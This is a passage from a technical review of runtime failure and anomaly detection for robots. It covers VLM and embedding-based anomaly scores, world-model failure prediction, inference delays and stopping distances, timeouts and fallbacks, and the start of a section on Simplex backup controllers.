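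Asking a VLM directly was not clearly better on such scenes. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) also found that prompting alone often missed critical driving anomalies and raised false alarms. The paper instead had the model describe the street, infrastructure, moving objects and surroundings separately before judging the whole scene, which takes longer.

### Scoring how things move

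A list of objects barely changes when a robot arm drops what it is holding. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast detector for such problems. It checks whether the motion of the arm and the objects fits the arm's assigned task.

The segmentation model SAM2 outlines the objects named in the task, such as a ball and a drawer, and tracks them through the video. The software samples points inside each outline, turning a short window of video into a set of moving points, x. It combines x with a context, c, which contains the robot's joint angles, gripper state and hand position, and a code for the task.

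A normalizing flow then estimates how probable the motion is. It is a chain of reversible transformations, here 12 of them, that training adjusts until the motions from successful demonstrations land in a simple bell-shaped cloud around a center μ assigned to the task. If yₖ is the result after step k and z is the final result, then

log p(x | c) = log p(z | c) + Σₖ log |det(∂yₖ/∂yₖ₋₁)|

The first term is a constant minus ½‖z − μ‖², so it falls as the transformed motion z gets farther from the task's center μ. The second term corrects for how much each transformation stretches or squeezes space. The anomaly score is −log p(x | c). For each task, the threshold is the average score on one set of successful demonstrations plus a chosen quantile of the deviations from that average in a second set.

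Zhou and colleagues compared RC-NF with three leading VLMs of 2025 and with FailDetect, an earlier flow-based detector, on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Anomaly-10. The VLMs received a prompt adapted from Sentinel's and rated the robot's behavior from 0 to 10 once a second. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

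| Detector | Gripper fails to close | Object slips | Object goes to the wrong place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| FailDetect | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| RC-NF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The VLMs came close to RC-NF on the first two problems but performed at about chance level on the third, in which the arm carried a book toward the wrong compartment of a desk organizer. RC-NF learned from 50 demonstrations of each task, while the VLMs received a written description and 256-by-256-pixel images. The gap therefore reflects differences in both the methods and the information each detector had.

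RC-NF relied heavily on the robot's own state. Without it, the AUC for detecting a gripper that failed to close fell from 0.93 to 0.63, because the untouched object looked normal and only its relation to the arm was wrong. RC-NF also needed the task code when the same motion was right for one task and wrong for another. Zhou and colleagues added demonstrations in which the correct task was to put the book in the other compartments. RC-NF still detected the error when the book belonged at the back, but without the task code its AUC fell to about 0.6.

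The whole calculation takes 86.7 ms per frame on a consumer graphics card, including 50 ms for SAM2. That total is just fast enough for a camera running at ten frames per second. When a real arm was putting a ball into a drawer, RC-NF reacted if the drawer closed or the ball ended up back on the table. These were single-episode demonstrations, so they don't establish how often it would miss a failure.

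RC-NF places no points on anything outside the task. If bleach leaked beside the drawer, the ball and arm could still move normally, which would keep the score low. AESOP's text score could flag the bleach if the object detector named it, but it would probably miss a ball slipping slowly from the gripper.

In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) measured the second weakness on a real robotic crane. They wrote the crane's positions and commands as text and scored them with an AESOP-style embedding. Their own detector used a world model to predict the crane's next state from its recent motion and the operator's command, then compared the prediction with what happened. Over 240 runs, some with weakened motors or a struck load, the world model had an average precision of 0.93, the text embedding 0.47, and a random signal 0.17. Average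 precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the alarm threshold varies. With noisier measurements from cameras alone, the world model scored 0.77 and the text embedding 0.24. AESOP was designed to recognize strange objects and situations, not weak motors, so the test shows the limits of the text score but shows little about how well AESOP does its intended task.

### Novelty is not danger

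A novelty score can raise false alarms when a policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions, as happened in the box-closing task that Agia and colleagues used for Sentinel. In Agia's dissertation, a CLIP-based detector raised false alarms on 5% of successful runs with familiar boxes, but on every successful run with boxes of new sizes. The policy still closed 41% of the new boxes, and the detector could not distinguish those runs from the failures. STAC raised false alarms on only 7% of those successful runs.

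Novelty can still be a useful warning sign. In a simpler task, pushing a T-shaped block, unfamiliar scenes often led to failure, and embedding similarity performed well. Novelty was less closely linked to failure for π0.5, a recent VLA. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis scores detected π0.5's failures with balanced accuracies between about 0.54 and 0.70.

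A second model can remove some of the alarms about harmless anomalies. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compares image patches with stored demonstrations and passes each anomaly to a small VLM. The VLM receives the current image, the closest moment in a demonstration and a map of the suspicious regions, and decides whether the robot may continue. In a soldering task, harmless anomalies included stray screws on the work surface. When the researchers counted these as normal, the share of normal frames that the patch detector correctly passed fell by 23 percentage points. The VLM recovered much of this loss, and the combined system caught 85.8% of failure frames and correctly passed 74.8% of normal frames. The VLM also dismissed a few real failures.

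No such filter can catch a familiar hazard that never reaches it, such as the forklift among the three stored scenes. If the object list reads "forklift in the aisle" both when the forklift is parked and when it is about to hit the robot, both scenes produce the same vector and score exactly −1. Lowering the threshold would not help, because −1 is the lowest possible score. Stored recordings can also make a hazard look normal. If the robot once rolled through a puddle without visible harm and engineers kept the recording, the next puddle may raise no alarm.

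The right response can also depend on what the robot does. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, point out that the same driving scene can contain normal or anomalous behavior. A score based only on the scene would be the same whether the car stopped or drove on. Their monitor first has a VLM predict the action that the scene requires, without showing it what the car did, and then compares the prediction with the car's motion. On 235 generated clips, it caught 77% of the anomalies with a 12% false-alarm rate, while a VLM that judged the video in one step caught 54% with a 7% false-alarm rate.

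### When ordinary conditions change

A threshold is valid only while ordinary scenes resemble the stored ones. New packaging, a repainted floor or winter light through the loading door could persistently raise the scores of harmless frames. Motion detectors have the same problem. Beddow and colleagues warn that theirs could raise false alarms if a mobile robot moved onto different terrain, and they suggest updating the reference data periodically.

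Some detectors are tied even more closely to one setting. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) fine-tunes a vision model on images from successful runs of a single task and flags any image too far from its nearest stored neighbor. A new task would require new recordings and a new threshold.

Sinha and colleagues propose letting the fast detector learn from the slow reasoner, so that an anomaly judged harmless would not set off a second alarm. This would keep the record of ordinary scenes current and reduce the number of slow queries, but it would also make mistakes permanent. If the slow reasoner once mistook a puddle of bleach for a reflection, the robot would add the puddle to that record, and similar puddles would no longer reach the slow reasoner. A person could review each addition first, but this would mean more false alarms in the meantime.

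## Predicting failures before they happen

A fast detector scores what the camera shows now, so it usually responds only after something looks or moves wrong. By then, a gripper may have knocked the cup over, or the warehouse robot may be too close to the puddle to stop. Some newer monitors also use the actions the policy is about to take. They rely on a world model, which learns to predict future observations, or a compressed form of them, from the current observation and a proposed action.

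### From planned actions to an alarm

Many learned policies output a chunk of several actions at once, which gives the monitor something to test before the robot moves. An encoder E turns the current camera image o into a vector, ẑ₀ = E(o). The world model P combines this vector with the first planned action to predict the next vector, combines that prediction with the second action, and so on for H steps:

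ẑₖ₊₁ = P(ẑₖ, aₖ)

The number of steps, H, is the prediction horizon. A judge then turns the predicted vectors into a risk score, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. If the warehouse robot's policy plans to keep driving straight, each prediction should represent the view 15 cm farther along the aisle than the one before, until one represents the robot in the puddle.

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) described an early version for robot arms. The policy could act on predicted vectors as well as real ones, so the software could alternate between policy and world model to simulate the robot's next ten steps. It sampled 200 of these futures and averaged their risk scores. To avoid collecting real failures, the researchers trained the risk classifier on the moments just before a human operator stepped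 in.

The monitor's alarm called a person to watch the robot. On a real arm that packed coffee pods, the robot and its human helper succeeded in 92.5% of attempts by the third round of training, compared with 57.5% with an earlier method for deciding when to ask for help. The monitor and a human operator agreed on only about 20% to 32% of the time steps that either one considered risky, depending on the task. The tasks were also slow, and a person could easily correct a mistake.

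### Judging a predicted future

The judge can be a classifier trained on failed runs, a VLM, or a comparison between the prediction and what the cameras later show.

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) cancels grasps that it predicts will fail. When the policy's plan contains a command to close the gripper, a world model predicts a vector representing the scene shortly after the closing, and a classifier checks whether that vector resembles a failure. The world model learned from unlabeled recordings, and the classifier from about 250 labeled grasps per task. In 50 live attempts per task, the monitor caught 88% of the failed cup grasps and 86% of the failed pencil grasps, with false alarms on 8% and 11% of the good ones. It caught every failed box grasp but also flagged a quarter of the good ones. The prediction added information, since the full monitor had AUCs between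 0.90 and 0.97, while a classifier that used only the current view had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86 on the same attempts.

A VLM can apply a new definition of failure given in words, while a classifier is tied to the definition in its training labels. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Foresight to Forethought* with a system called FOREWARN. To pick up a cup, for example, the policy proposes 100 plans, which the software sorts into six groups. A world model predicts 64 steps of each, about 4.3 s at 15 steps a second. The VLM, a fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters, describes each outcome in a sentence (for example, that the robot grasps the cup by the handle) and then picks the plan whose outcome best suits the task.

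With the original instructions for the cup, FOREWARN and a classifier that used the same predictions both succeeded in 80% of 20 trials. Wu and colleagues then added to the instructions that the handle was covered in oil. FOREWARN still succeeded in 80% of trials, but the classifier failed in all of them, presumably because it still favored the handle. They also tested both as failure monitors that accepted or rejected a single plan. When the instructions changed, FOREWARN's average accuracy fell from 83% to 75% and the classifier's fell from 85% to 23%.

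FOREWARN's VLM takes the world model's vectors directly as input, and its descriptions were correct 82% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 35% of the time when given images decoded from the same predictions. It reached 52% with real camera images of the outcomes, so errors in the predicted images explain only part of the gap. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was not fine-tuned for these tasks, so a current model might do better. FOREWARN also assumes that at least one of the six plans it chooses from is acceptable, which is a more serious limitation for safety.

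The remaining approach stores each prediction and compares it with the camera image when the predicted moment arrives. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) describes a method called FFDC, in which the robot cuts its current chunk of actions short or makes a new plan if the two differ too much. The crane monitor of Beddow and colleagues worked on the same principle. Such a monitor can work without examples of failure, but it raises an alarm only after events have departed from the prediction. It would also miss a failure that the world model had predicted correctly, because the image would match the prediction.

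### Foresight and ReAP

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) and *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) both use classifiers to monitor whole tasks.

| | Foresight | ReAP |
|---|---|---|
| What the world model predicts | Vectors from a large video model, over the next chunk of actions | A vector trained to separate failed from successful runs, 1 or 10 steps ahead |
| Training labels | Whether each run succeeded | Whether each run succeeded |
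| Balanced accuracy in simulation | 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78 on three benchmarks | 0.77, 0.87, 0.79 and 0.78 with four policies |
| Real robots | Two types of arm, four policies, AUC 0.79 to 0.93 | A two-armed robot, three tasks, balanced accuracy 0.71, 0.90 and 0.80 |
| Computing time | 184 ms | 10 ms for the current image, 14 ms on top of the policy for the prediction |
| Average warning before failure | Not reported | 8.1% and 4.5% of the run's length with two policies |

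The accuracies are not directly comparable, because ReAP's simulation figures are averages over five threshold settings and Foresight's come from the best setting on each benchmark.

Foresight's classifier uses all the predictions made since the start of the task, because the same view can mean different things at different stages. An object on the table is normal before a grasp but suggests a failure after the robot has tried to lift it. A version that classified each moment separately had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.59 on the real robots.

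Foresight's advantage was largest on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household tasks that take 8,557 steps on average. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best competing method. Its lead was smaller on AUC (0.76 against 0.72), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. On the shortest benchmark, Foresight was slightly behind, at 0.89 against 0.91. Zhang and colleagues computed AUC from the highest score anywhere in a run, so an alarm in the last second counted as much as an early one.

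The detector did not transfer reliably between policies. When trained on runs of π0.5, it had an AUC of 0.94 on ACT, a simpler policy, but when trained on ACT, it had an AUC of only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5's recoveries from mistakes caused the difference. The policy sometimes missed one toy, picked up the next and then returned for the first, which a detector trained on ACT could mistake for a failure.

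ReAP has a detector and a predictor that share one classifier. The detector scores the current image, while the predictor estimates what the detector's vector will be after the planned actions and scores that. Either one can raise the alarm. Every frame of a successful run gets the training label 0. In a failed run of T frames, frame t gets the label t/(T − 1), which rises from 0 to 1, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. Replacing the planned actions with actions from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67, so the predictor does depend on the planned actions.

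Liu, Qing and colleagues measured how early the alarms came by having a VLM estimate when each failure had begun. Among the failures that ReAP caught, its alarms came an average of 43 frames before that point with the OpenVLA model and 24 frames before it with π0, a predecessor of π0.5. At 20 frames a second, this would be about 2.2 s and 1.2 s.

The world model's horizon can't explain most of that lead, since the predictor predicted only one step ahead with OpenVLA and ten with π0. The classifier had probably learned to recognize early signs of trouble, but some alarms may have been premature. An oversensitive monitor can also have a long lead. For example, Diff-DAgger, an older method, had an average lead of 12% of the run's length with π0 and caught nearly every failure, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.53. In one test, ReAP raised false alarms on 3 of 90 successful runs with π0 and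 on 21 of 75 with OpenVLA.

A monitor can also warn fairly early without a world model. The detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses the VLA's internal vectors and raises alarms close to when a failure begins. To test whether an early alarm is worth acting on, *RESCUE* (2026) compares the interventions that alarms trigger.

### How far ahead to predict

At full speed, the warehouse robot covers its stopping distance of 1.125 m in 0.75 s, so the predicted accident must be at least 0.75 s away when the robot starts to brake. The monitor also has to wait for a camera frame and do its computation. The prediction must therefore reach at least this far ahead:

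T = t_frame + t_compute + v/2a

With 0.1 s for the frame and Foresight's 0.18 s of computation, T is about 1.03 s, or 11 predicted frames. With the 3.7 s FOREWARN takes to predict, describe and choose, T is 4.55 s, or 46 frames. FOREWARN predicts only 4.3 s ahead, slightly less than T, so the robot would still roll into the puddle. An arm can often hold still while a VLM chooses a plan, but a robot driving down an aisle keeps getting closer to the hazard.

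A longer horizon costs accuracy because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose that every step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε. After H steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

With ε = 1 cm and L = 1.1, this limit is about 19 cm after 11 steps but nearly 8 m after 46. With L = 1, it would be only 46 cm after 46 steps. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel out. *WoVR* (2026), which uses a world model to train robot policies, describes how errors can build up in practice during a long prediction until the model predicts success where the real attempt failed.

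ReAP gained little from a longer prediction horizon. Liu, Qing and colleagues tested horizons from 1 to 30 steps with π0, and the predictor's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.84. The alarms came slightly later with 30 steps than with 10. ContactGuard partly avoids the trade-off by predicting only when a grasp is imminent, so a short horizon covers the critical moment. The warehouse robot has no such cue, because a puddle can appear anywhere along the aisle.

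### Hazards that can't be foreseen this way

A world model can extrapolate the motion of a forklift that is already crossing the aisle, but it can't predict that a person will step out from behind a shelf if nothing in the camera images or planned actions indicates that someone is there. If a person appears 1 m ahead and stands still, the robot reaches them in 0.67 s, which is too soon to stop even if it starts braking immediately. The robot therefore has to slow down before it reaches the blind spot. With a total delay of 0.28 s, it can stop within 1 m if it is moving at about 1.16 m/s or slower.

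Engineers can also search for bad outcomes that are possible but unlikely. *StressDream* (2026) steers a world model's predictions toward unsafe outcomes while keeping them plausible. Without the plausibility requirement, the predicted outcomes were worse than any possible in the simulated system. In a warehouse, a search like this might predict a person behind every shelf, so someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies slowing the robot down.

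Events missing from the training data are harder to handle because the monitor may give no sign that its prediction is unreliable. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) points out that generative models can make confident predictions far from their training data. Even 200 sampled futures that agree can therefore all be wrong. The 2023 monitor of Liu, Dass and colleagues partly guards against this by raising an alarm when predicted vectors are too far from those of human demonstrations. The classifier is also weaker on unfamiliar tasks. ReAP's balanced accuracy was only 0.68 on three tasks left out of its training.

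The bleach example shows another limit. A world model trained on dry floors would probably predict that the robot will roll straight on, and it could well be right. Much of the harm comes later, from the bleach on the wheels, so a classifier trained on failed deliveries would find no failure in the prediction. A VLM could recognize the danger in the same prediction if the predicted vectors still represented the puddle.

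### Predicted successes that were real failures

World models can also miss ordinary failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the robot's actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by weakening its grip or making it let go of an object too early. They ran the altered actions to see which ones failed, then checked what released world models predicted for them. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Goal, one model scored 79% of 484 failures as successes, compared with about 70% of the real successes. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

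The same happened with a real arm moving a cup. A world model adapted to the arm was tested twice, on 15 failed attempts each time. In 13 attempts in one test and all 15 in the other, its predicted final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. Xu and colleagues point to a gap in the training data. If the recordings show only one action from each starting situation, a model can fit them without learning what a different action would have done. Fine-tuning on the altered runs reduced the share of LIBERO-Goal failures scored as successes to 30%, but the share of successes scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

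A model can have a low rate of false successes without being able to tell failures from successes. On another benchmark, LIBERO-10, the released model labeled only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also labeled more than 99% of successes as failures.

How often models wrongly predict success varies widely. For *MiraBench* (2026), people judged about 30 predicted videos per model, including versions with changes that should have made the task fail. DreamDojo-2B still showed a success in 60% of cases, Happy Horse in 38% and Wan2.1-14B in none. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline world models showed completed tasks after failed grasps, and that the success rates they predicted for robot policies were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points.

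Each of these false successes could become a missed alarm in a monitor. ReAP also checks the current image separately, which gives some protection, though usually with less warning. In one test with π0, this check caught nine failures that the predictor had missed, out of 60.

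## Inference delay, onboard computers and network links

A correct alarm is useless if it arrives when the robot can no longer stop. Suppose a robot moves at speed v and brakes at a rate a, and that a total delay T passes between the moment a hazard becomes recognizable in the camera image and the moment the brakes act. The robot stops in time only if

vT + v²/2a ≤ D

where D is the distance at which the hazard becomes recognizable. The warehouse robot's braking distance is 1.125 m, so with a delay of 0.05 s it has to recognize the puddle from about 1.2 m away. With 3.1 s it needs 5.8 m, and with 18.9 s it needs 29 m, a distance at which a thin film of liquid would hardly show in the image.

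These delays are close to those Sinha and colleagues measured for AESOP in 2024. Their drone carried a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robots, and sent its slow queries to OpenAI's models in the cloud.

| Step | Where it ran | Mean time | Standard deviation | Distance the warehouse robot would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Onboard | 25 ms | 2 ms | 1.2 m |
| MPNet, small embedding model | Onboard | 28 ms | 5 ms | 1.2 m |
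| Mistral, large embedding model | Onboard | 0.32 s | 0.08 s | 1.6 m |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning | Cloud | 3.10 s | 0.85 s | 5.8 m |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | Cloud | 18.88 s | 3.92 s | 29 m |

### Where the time goes

The model's computing time is one part of T. The camera first has to expose and deliver a frame, which can take 0.1 s at ten frames a second. The model then encodes the image and processes it together with the prompt, a stage called prefill, before it generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model runs on a remote computer, the image and the answer also have to cross a network. Some monitors wait for a second alarm before they act, and the brakes take a moment to respond.

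For an answer of n tokens, the computing time is roughly p + nt, where p is the prefill time and t the time per token. In *LiteVLA-H*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured p at about 48 ms and t at about 1.4 ms for a drone model with 256 million parameters on a Jetson AGX Orin. A single token took 51 ms, one sentence 150 ms and three sentences 165 ms. If the warehouse robot waited 0.1 s for a frame, asked this model for two one-sentence answers in a row to confirm the alarm, and needed 0.1 s for its brakes to respond, T would be 0.5 s and the required distance 1.9 m.

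With larger models, writing the answer can take most of the time. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 robot policies on the Jetson AGX Thor, the Orin's successor. Those that wrote their output token by token needed 20 to 52 ms per token. A whole call took between 77 ms and 6.3 s, and the number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation. The slowest policy had a moderate 3.8 billion parameters but wrote 208 tokens per call. A monitor's language model generates text in the same way, so at these speeds a 100-token assessment would take 2 to 5.2 s. The warehouse robot would then need to recognize the puddle from 4.1 to 8.9 m away.

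Timing the model alone can greatly understate the delay. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran driving models on a full-size car. One of them, DriveVA, computed for 1.03 s, but the plan was finished 1.50 s after the camera reading, mostly because the software also had to convert, compress and pass on images. The car followed each plan until the next one arrived, so the image behind the plan in use was typically 2.26 s old. The warehouse robot would travel 1.8 m in the 1.23 s between the model's computing time and that image age.

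A monitor that starts each query when the last one ends has a similar problem. If the puddle comes into view just after a query starts, the robot has to wait for that query and the next one to finish, so the delay can be twice the query time. The schedule can add more delay. In Runwal and colleagues' video tests, the model answered in about half a second, but a new window of video started only every two seconds.

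### Measured times for newer models

Runwal and colleagues got their half-second answers from Cosmos-Reason1-7B on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card that can draw 575 W. Before optimization, the model took about 25 s per answer on the same card. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives a rough way to estimate the time on a robot's computer. It calculates a minimum time of 108 ms for its own model on an RTX 5090 and 340 ms on a Jetson AGX Thor, which draws up to 130 W. By that ratio, the optimized Cosmos-Reason1-7B would need about 1.5 s on the Thor. The ratio varies between models, because the Thor's arithmetic is about as fast as the desktop card's but its memory is more than six times slower.

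Calculated times are also lower limits. The rover model took 225 ms on the RTX 5090, about twice the calculated minimum. The 52.6 ms that *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) calculates for the policy π0 on a Thor is likewise a lower limit. Some monitors have been timed only on hardware that no warehouse robot carries. Zhang and colleagues, for example, measured Foresight's 0.18 s on an H200, a data-center processor.

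Three other papers measured both typical and slow responses. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) used a world model to score 16 possible actions. *DynaHMRC* (2026) used language models to coordinate a team of robots. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested language models as monitors that check whether a driving VLA's planned path matches its written reasoning. These monitors read the path as text, so their response times include no image processing.

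| Model | Where it ran | Typical time | Slow case | Distance needed, typical and slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model (Zhong and colleagues) | Jetson AGX Orin | 0.59 s | 0.87 s | 2.0 m, 2.4 m |
| The same world model | Server on a local network | 0.17 s | 0.31 s | 1.4 m, 1.6 m |
| Qwen3-4B (*DynaHMRC*) | Jetson AGX Orin | 12.4 s | 20.1 s | 20 m, 31 m |
| GPT-4o (*DynaHMRC*) | Cloud | 6.1 s | 14.1 s | 10 m, 22 m |
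| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (*Drive the Thoughts*) | Cloud | 3.75 s | 12.3 s | 6.8 m, 20 m |
| Jev 1.14 (*Drive the Thoughts*) | Cloud | 0.10 s | 0.16 s | 1.3 m, 1.4 m |

The slow case is the 99th percentile for the world model, the longest time for *DynaHMRC* and the 95th percentile for *Drive the Thoughts*. Running a model onboard avoids the network but isn't necessarily faster. Qwen3-4B generated about 27 tokens a second on the Jetson and took twice as long on average as GPT-4o over the internet.

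### What a faster answer costs

Leaving out the model's written reasoning saves the most time, but it can raise the miss rate. In AESOP's 2024 air taxi test, GPT-4 classified anomalies as dangerous or harmless. When it reasoned first, it caught 89% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. When it answered directly, it caught 65% and raised false alarms on 6%. The faster GPT-3.5 caught 82% with reasoning but raised false alarms on 28%.

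Jev 1.14 returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. In *Drive the Thoughts*, it caught 23 of 26 mismatches between reasoning and path, compared with 21 for DeepSeek, but it raised false alarms on 22 of 74 matching pairs, compared with 7 for DeepSeek. A monitor like this could serve as a first check whose alarms only trigger a slower one. Qwen3.5-4B, though small, took 30.5 s on a data-center card, eight times as long as DeepSeek, because it wrote 4,757 tokens on average against DeepSeek's 691.

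Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so the processor has less data to move. Runwal and colleagues compared three versions of Cosmos-Reason1-7B on 5-second clips from a British hazard perception test:

| Weights | Hazards caught | False-alarm rate | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 77.3% | 47% | 0.485 s |
| 8-bit (INT8) | 75.8% | 45% | 0.787 s |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 10.6% | 10% | 0.436 s |

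The 4-bit version saved a twentieth of a second but performed no better than chance on video. The 8-bit version was slower than the original because converting the numbers back and forth took more time than the lower-precision arithmetic saved. On still images of damaged roads, the 4-bit version caught slightly more than the 8-bit one (47% against 45%) and was 40% faster, so a test on still images would not have revealed its failure on video. Since the 16-bit version also answered in under half a second, most of the improvement from 25 s must have come from changes other than reduced precision, such as faster attention software and a limit of three output tokens.

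Quantization can save much more time when the software is written for it. On the Thor, Xu, Tan and colleagues ran two policies 2.6 to 2.9 times faster by combining 4-bit weights with software that merges many small operations into fewer large ones. As they optimized one of the policies, GR00T N1.7, the share of its time spent preparing inputs on the CPU grew from 12% to 39%.

When Runwal and colleagues used a pruned prompt on the road images, the 4-bit model's detection rate fell from 47% to 6%, and the time per answer rose from 0.80 s to 0.85 s. With the shortest prompt, the software could not interpret any of the answers.

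Smaller images produce fewer tokens for the model to process. If engineers have to discard pixels, lowering the resolution may do less harm than cropping. Huang and colleagues found that cropping changed driving models' plans 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering the resolution to the same number of pixels. But they measured changes in plans, and a monitor looking for a faint puddle could need the detail that lower resolution removes. Farooq and colleagues' results suggest that using fewer video frames may do little harm.

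The software can process the fixed part of a prompt once and cache the result, which should leave the model's answers unchanged. Reusing an earlier answer for a scene that looks similar saves more time, but the system could miss a new hazard.

An asynchronous query lets the robot keep moving while the model computes. *IntentNav* (2026) describes a navigation robot that sends its next query when it is 0.5 m from its current waypoint, so much of the computing happens on the way. The answer does not arrive any sooner, however. After a 3.1 s query, the warehouse robot is 4.65 m past the point where it took the picture.

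Waiting for a second alarm to confirm the first adds delay. With Qwen3.5-4B in *Drive the Thoughts*, requiring alarms on two successive plans raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

### Power, heat and a shared processor

A 1 kWh battery powering nothing else could run a 575 W graphics card for less than two hours, or a Thor at its full 130 W for nearly eight. Small models need far less power. The Jetson that ran Williams and colleagues' drone model drew 18.5 W when the model only guided the drone and 24.2 W when it only described scenes.

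Processors slow down when they get hot or when the robot limits their power, so a short bench test in cool conditions underestimates the delay. *IntentNav* warns that its measured delays depend on temperature and power limits, and also on how many candidate images the model compares. A safety monitor could therefore respond more slowly in a cluttered aisle, where there could also be more hazards.

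The monitor may also compete with the policy for computing resources. When Huang and colleagues put the usual onboard load on their car's computer, three of five driving models exceeded a 1.2 s deadline. Computing times for three of the five differed from those in the laboratory by more than 10%, even with the same type of graphics card and the same inputs.

Williams and colleagues give guidance priority over scene descriptions, which run on every third cycle. They report 19.7 guidance commands and 6.7 descriptions a second from one processor. Running these one after another would take about two seconds of computing every second, so the rates are possible only if the two kinds of query run at the same time and barely slow each other. On a busy robot, the descriptions would probably fall behind first. A separate processor for the monitor avoids this but adds weight and uses more power.

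### When the answer is late or never comes

The average delay is unsuitable for a safety calculation because some responses take much longer. DeepSeek typically answered in 3.75 s, but one answer in 20 took more than 12.3 s, enough time for the warehouse robot to travel 18 m. Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and found that the response times clustered around two values, with a few outliers, so the mean of 3.1 s may not have been typical.

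They set the delay bound K to 4.3 s, the 95th percentile of those times. No answer exceeded it during their flights, but about 25 of the 500 test queries must have, and AESOP's safety proof assumes that no answer ever does. Ruling out late answers by testing takes many queries. Even if 500 independent queries were all answered in time, the true share of late answers could still be as high as about 0.6% (3/500, at 95% confidence). Delays are also rarely independent, since a congested network slows many queries in a row.

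A timer can enforce a bound that measurements can't prove. If no answer has arrived after K, the robot stops waiting and starts a fallback. Some late answers then cause unnecessary stops, but none leaves the robot driving on indefinitely. The distance to the hazard determines how long the timer can run:

t = (D − v²/2a)/v

If the robot recognizes the puddle from 5 m away, it can wait 2.6 s, less the time the camera and brakes need. That is shorter than GPT-3.5's average response time, so the timer would often run out. At 1 m/s, the robot could wait the full 4.3 s and still stop within 4.8 m, which is why AESOP's planner usually slows the robot while keeping its fallbacks within reach. Sinha and colleagues left the choice of fallback after a timeout to future work. Runwal and colleagues set a 1 s limit for their driving monitor and call for a watchdog, a separate timer that checks whether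 answers arrive in time.

Timeouts can be frequent even on a good network. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the round trip to the server took 9 ms at the median and 41 ms at the 99th percentile. They report that 0.4% of decisions missed a 300 ms limit and triggered a fallback on the robot. At about six decisions a second, that would be one fallback about every 40 s. The true rate may have been higher, since the 99th percentile for decision time was 310 ms, which means about 1% of decisions took longer than that. Stopping fully at every timeout would make the robot nearly useless, but their robot can switch to its own computer. A separate 14 ms check of each action against physical limits always runs onboard, so it works without a connection.

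Repeating the last command when a model's answer is late is dangerous. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, a car that did this whenever its driving model missed a 500 ms deadline crashed on 80% to 90% of the routes. When they froze the camera image for up to 3 s but kept supplying the car's current speed and position, collisions stayed near their normal rate. Old images are a bigger problem for a monitor, because they don't show a hazard that has just appeared. Each verdict should therefore include the time its image was taken, and the robot should discard a "continue" verdict if the image is too old.

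If a monitor reports only anomalies, the robot can't tell a clear aisle from a failed connection, because it receives no message in either case. A regular signal, or heartbeat, lets the robot detect a lost connection and react before it meets a hazard. If the robot then relies on an onboard model that takes 12.4 s, like Qwen3-4B on the Jetson, and can recognize hazards from 5 m away, it has to slow to 0.4 m/s to get an answer before reaching them. It could instead keep its speed and brake at every alarm from the fast detector, but false alarms could make it brake every few seconds.

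## Switching to a backup controller in time

An alarm helps only if the backup controller takes over while it can still keep the robot safe. The Simplex architecture is a long-established way to time this switch. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) trace its origins to testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software on running machines.

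### Two controllers and a decision module

In a Simplex architecture, an unverified controller, here the nominal policy, does the task. A verified backup, such as a routine that brakes in a straight line, is simple enough for engineers to prove how it behaves. At every control step, a decision module selects which of the two drives the motors.

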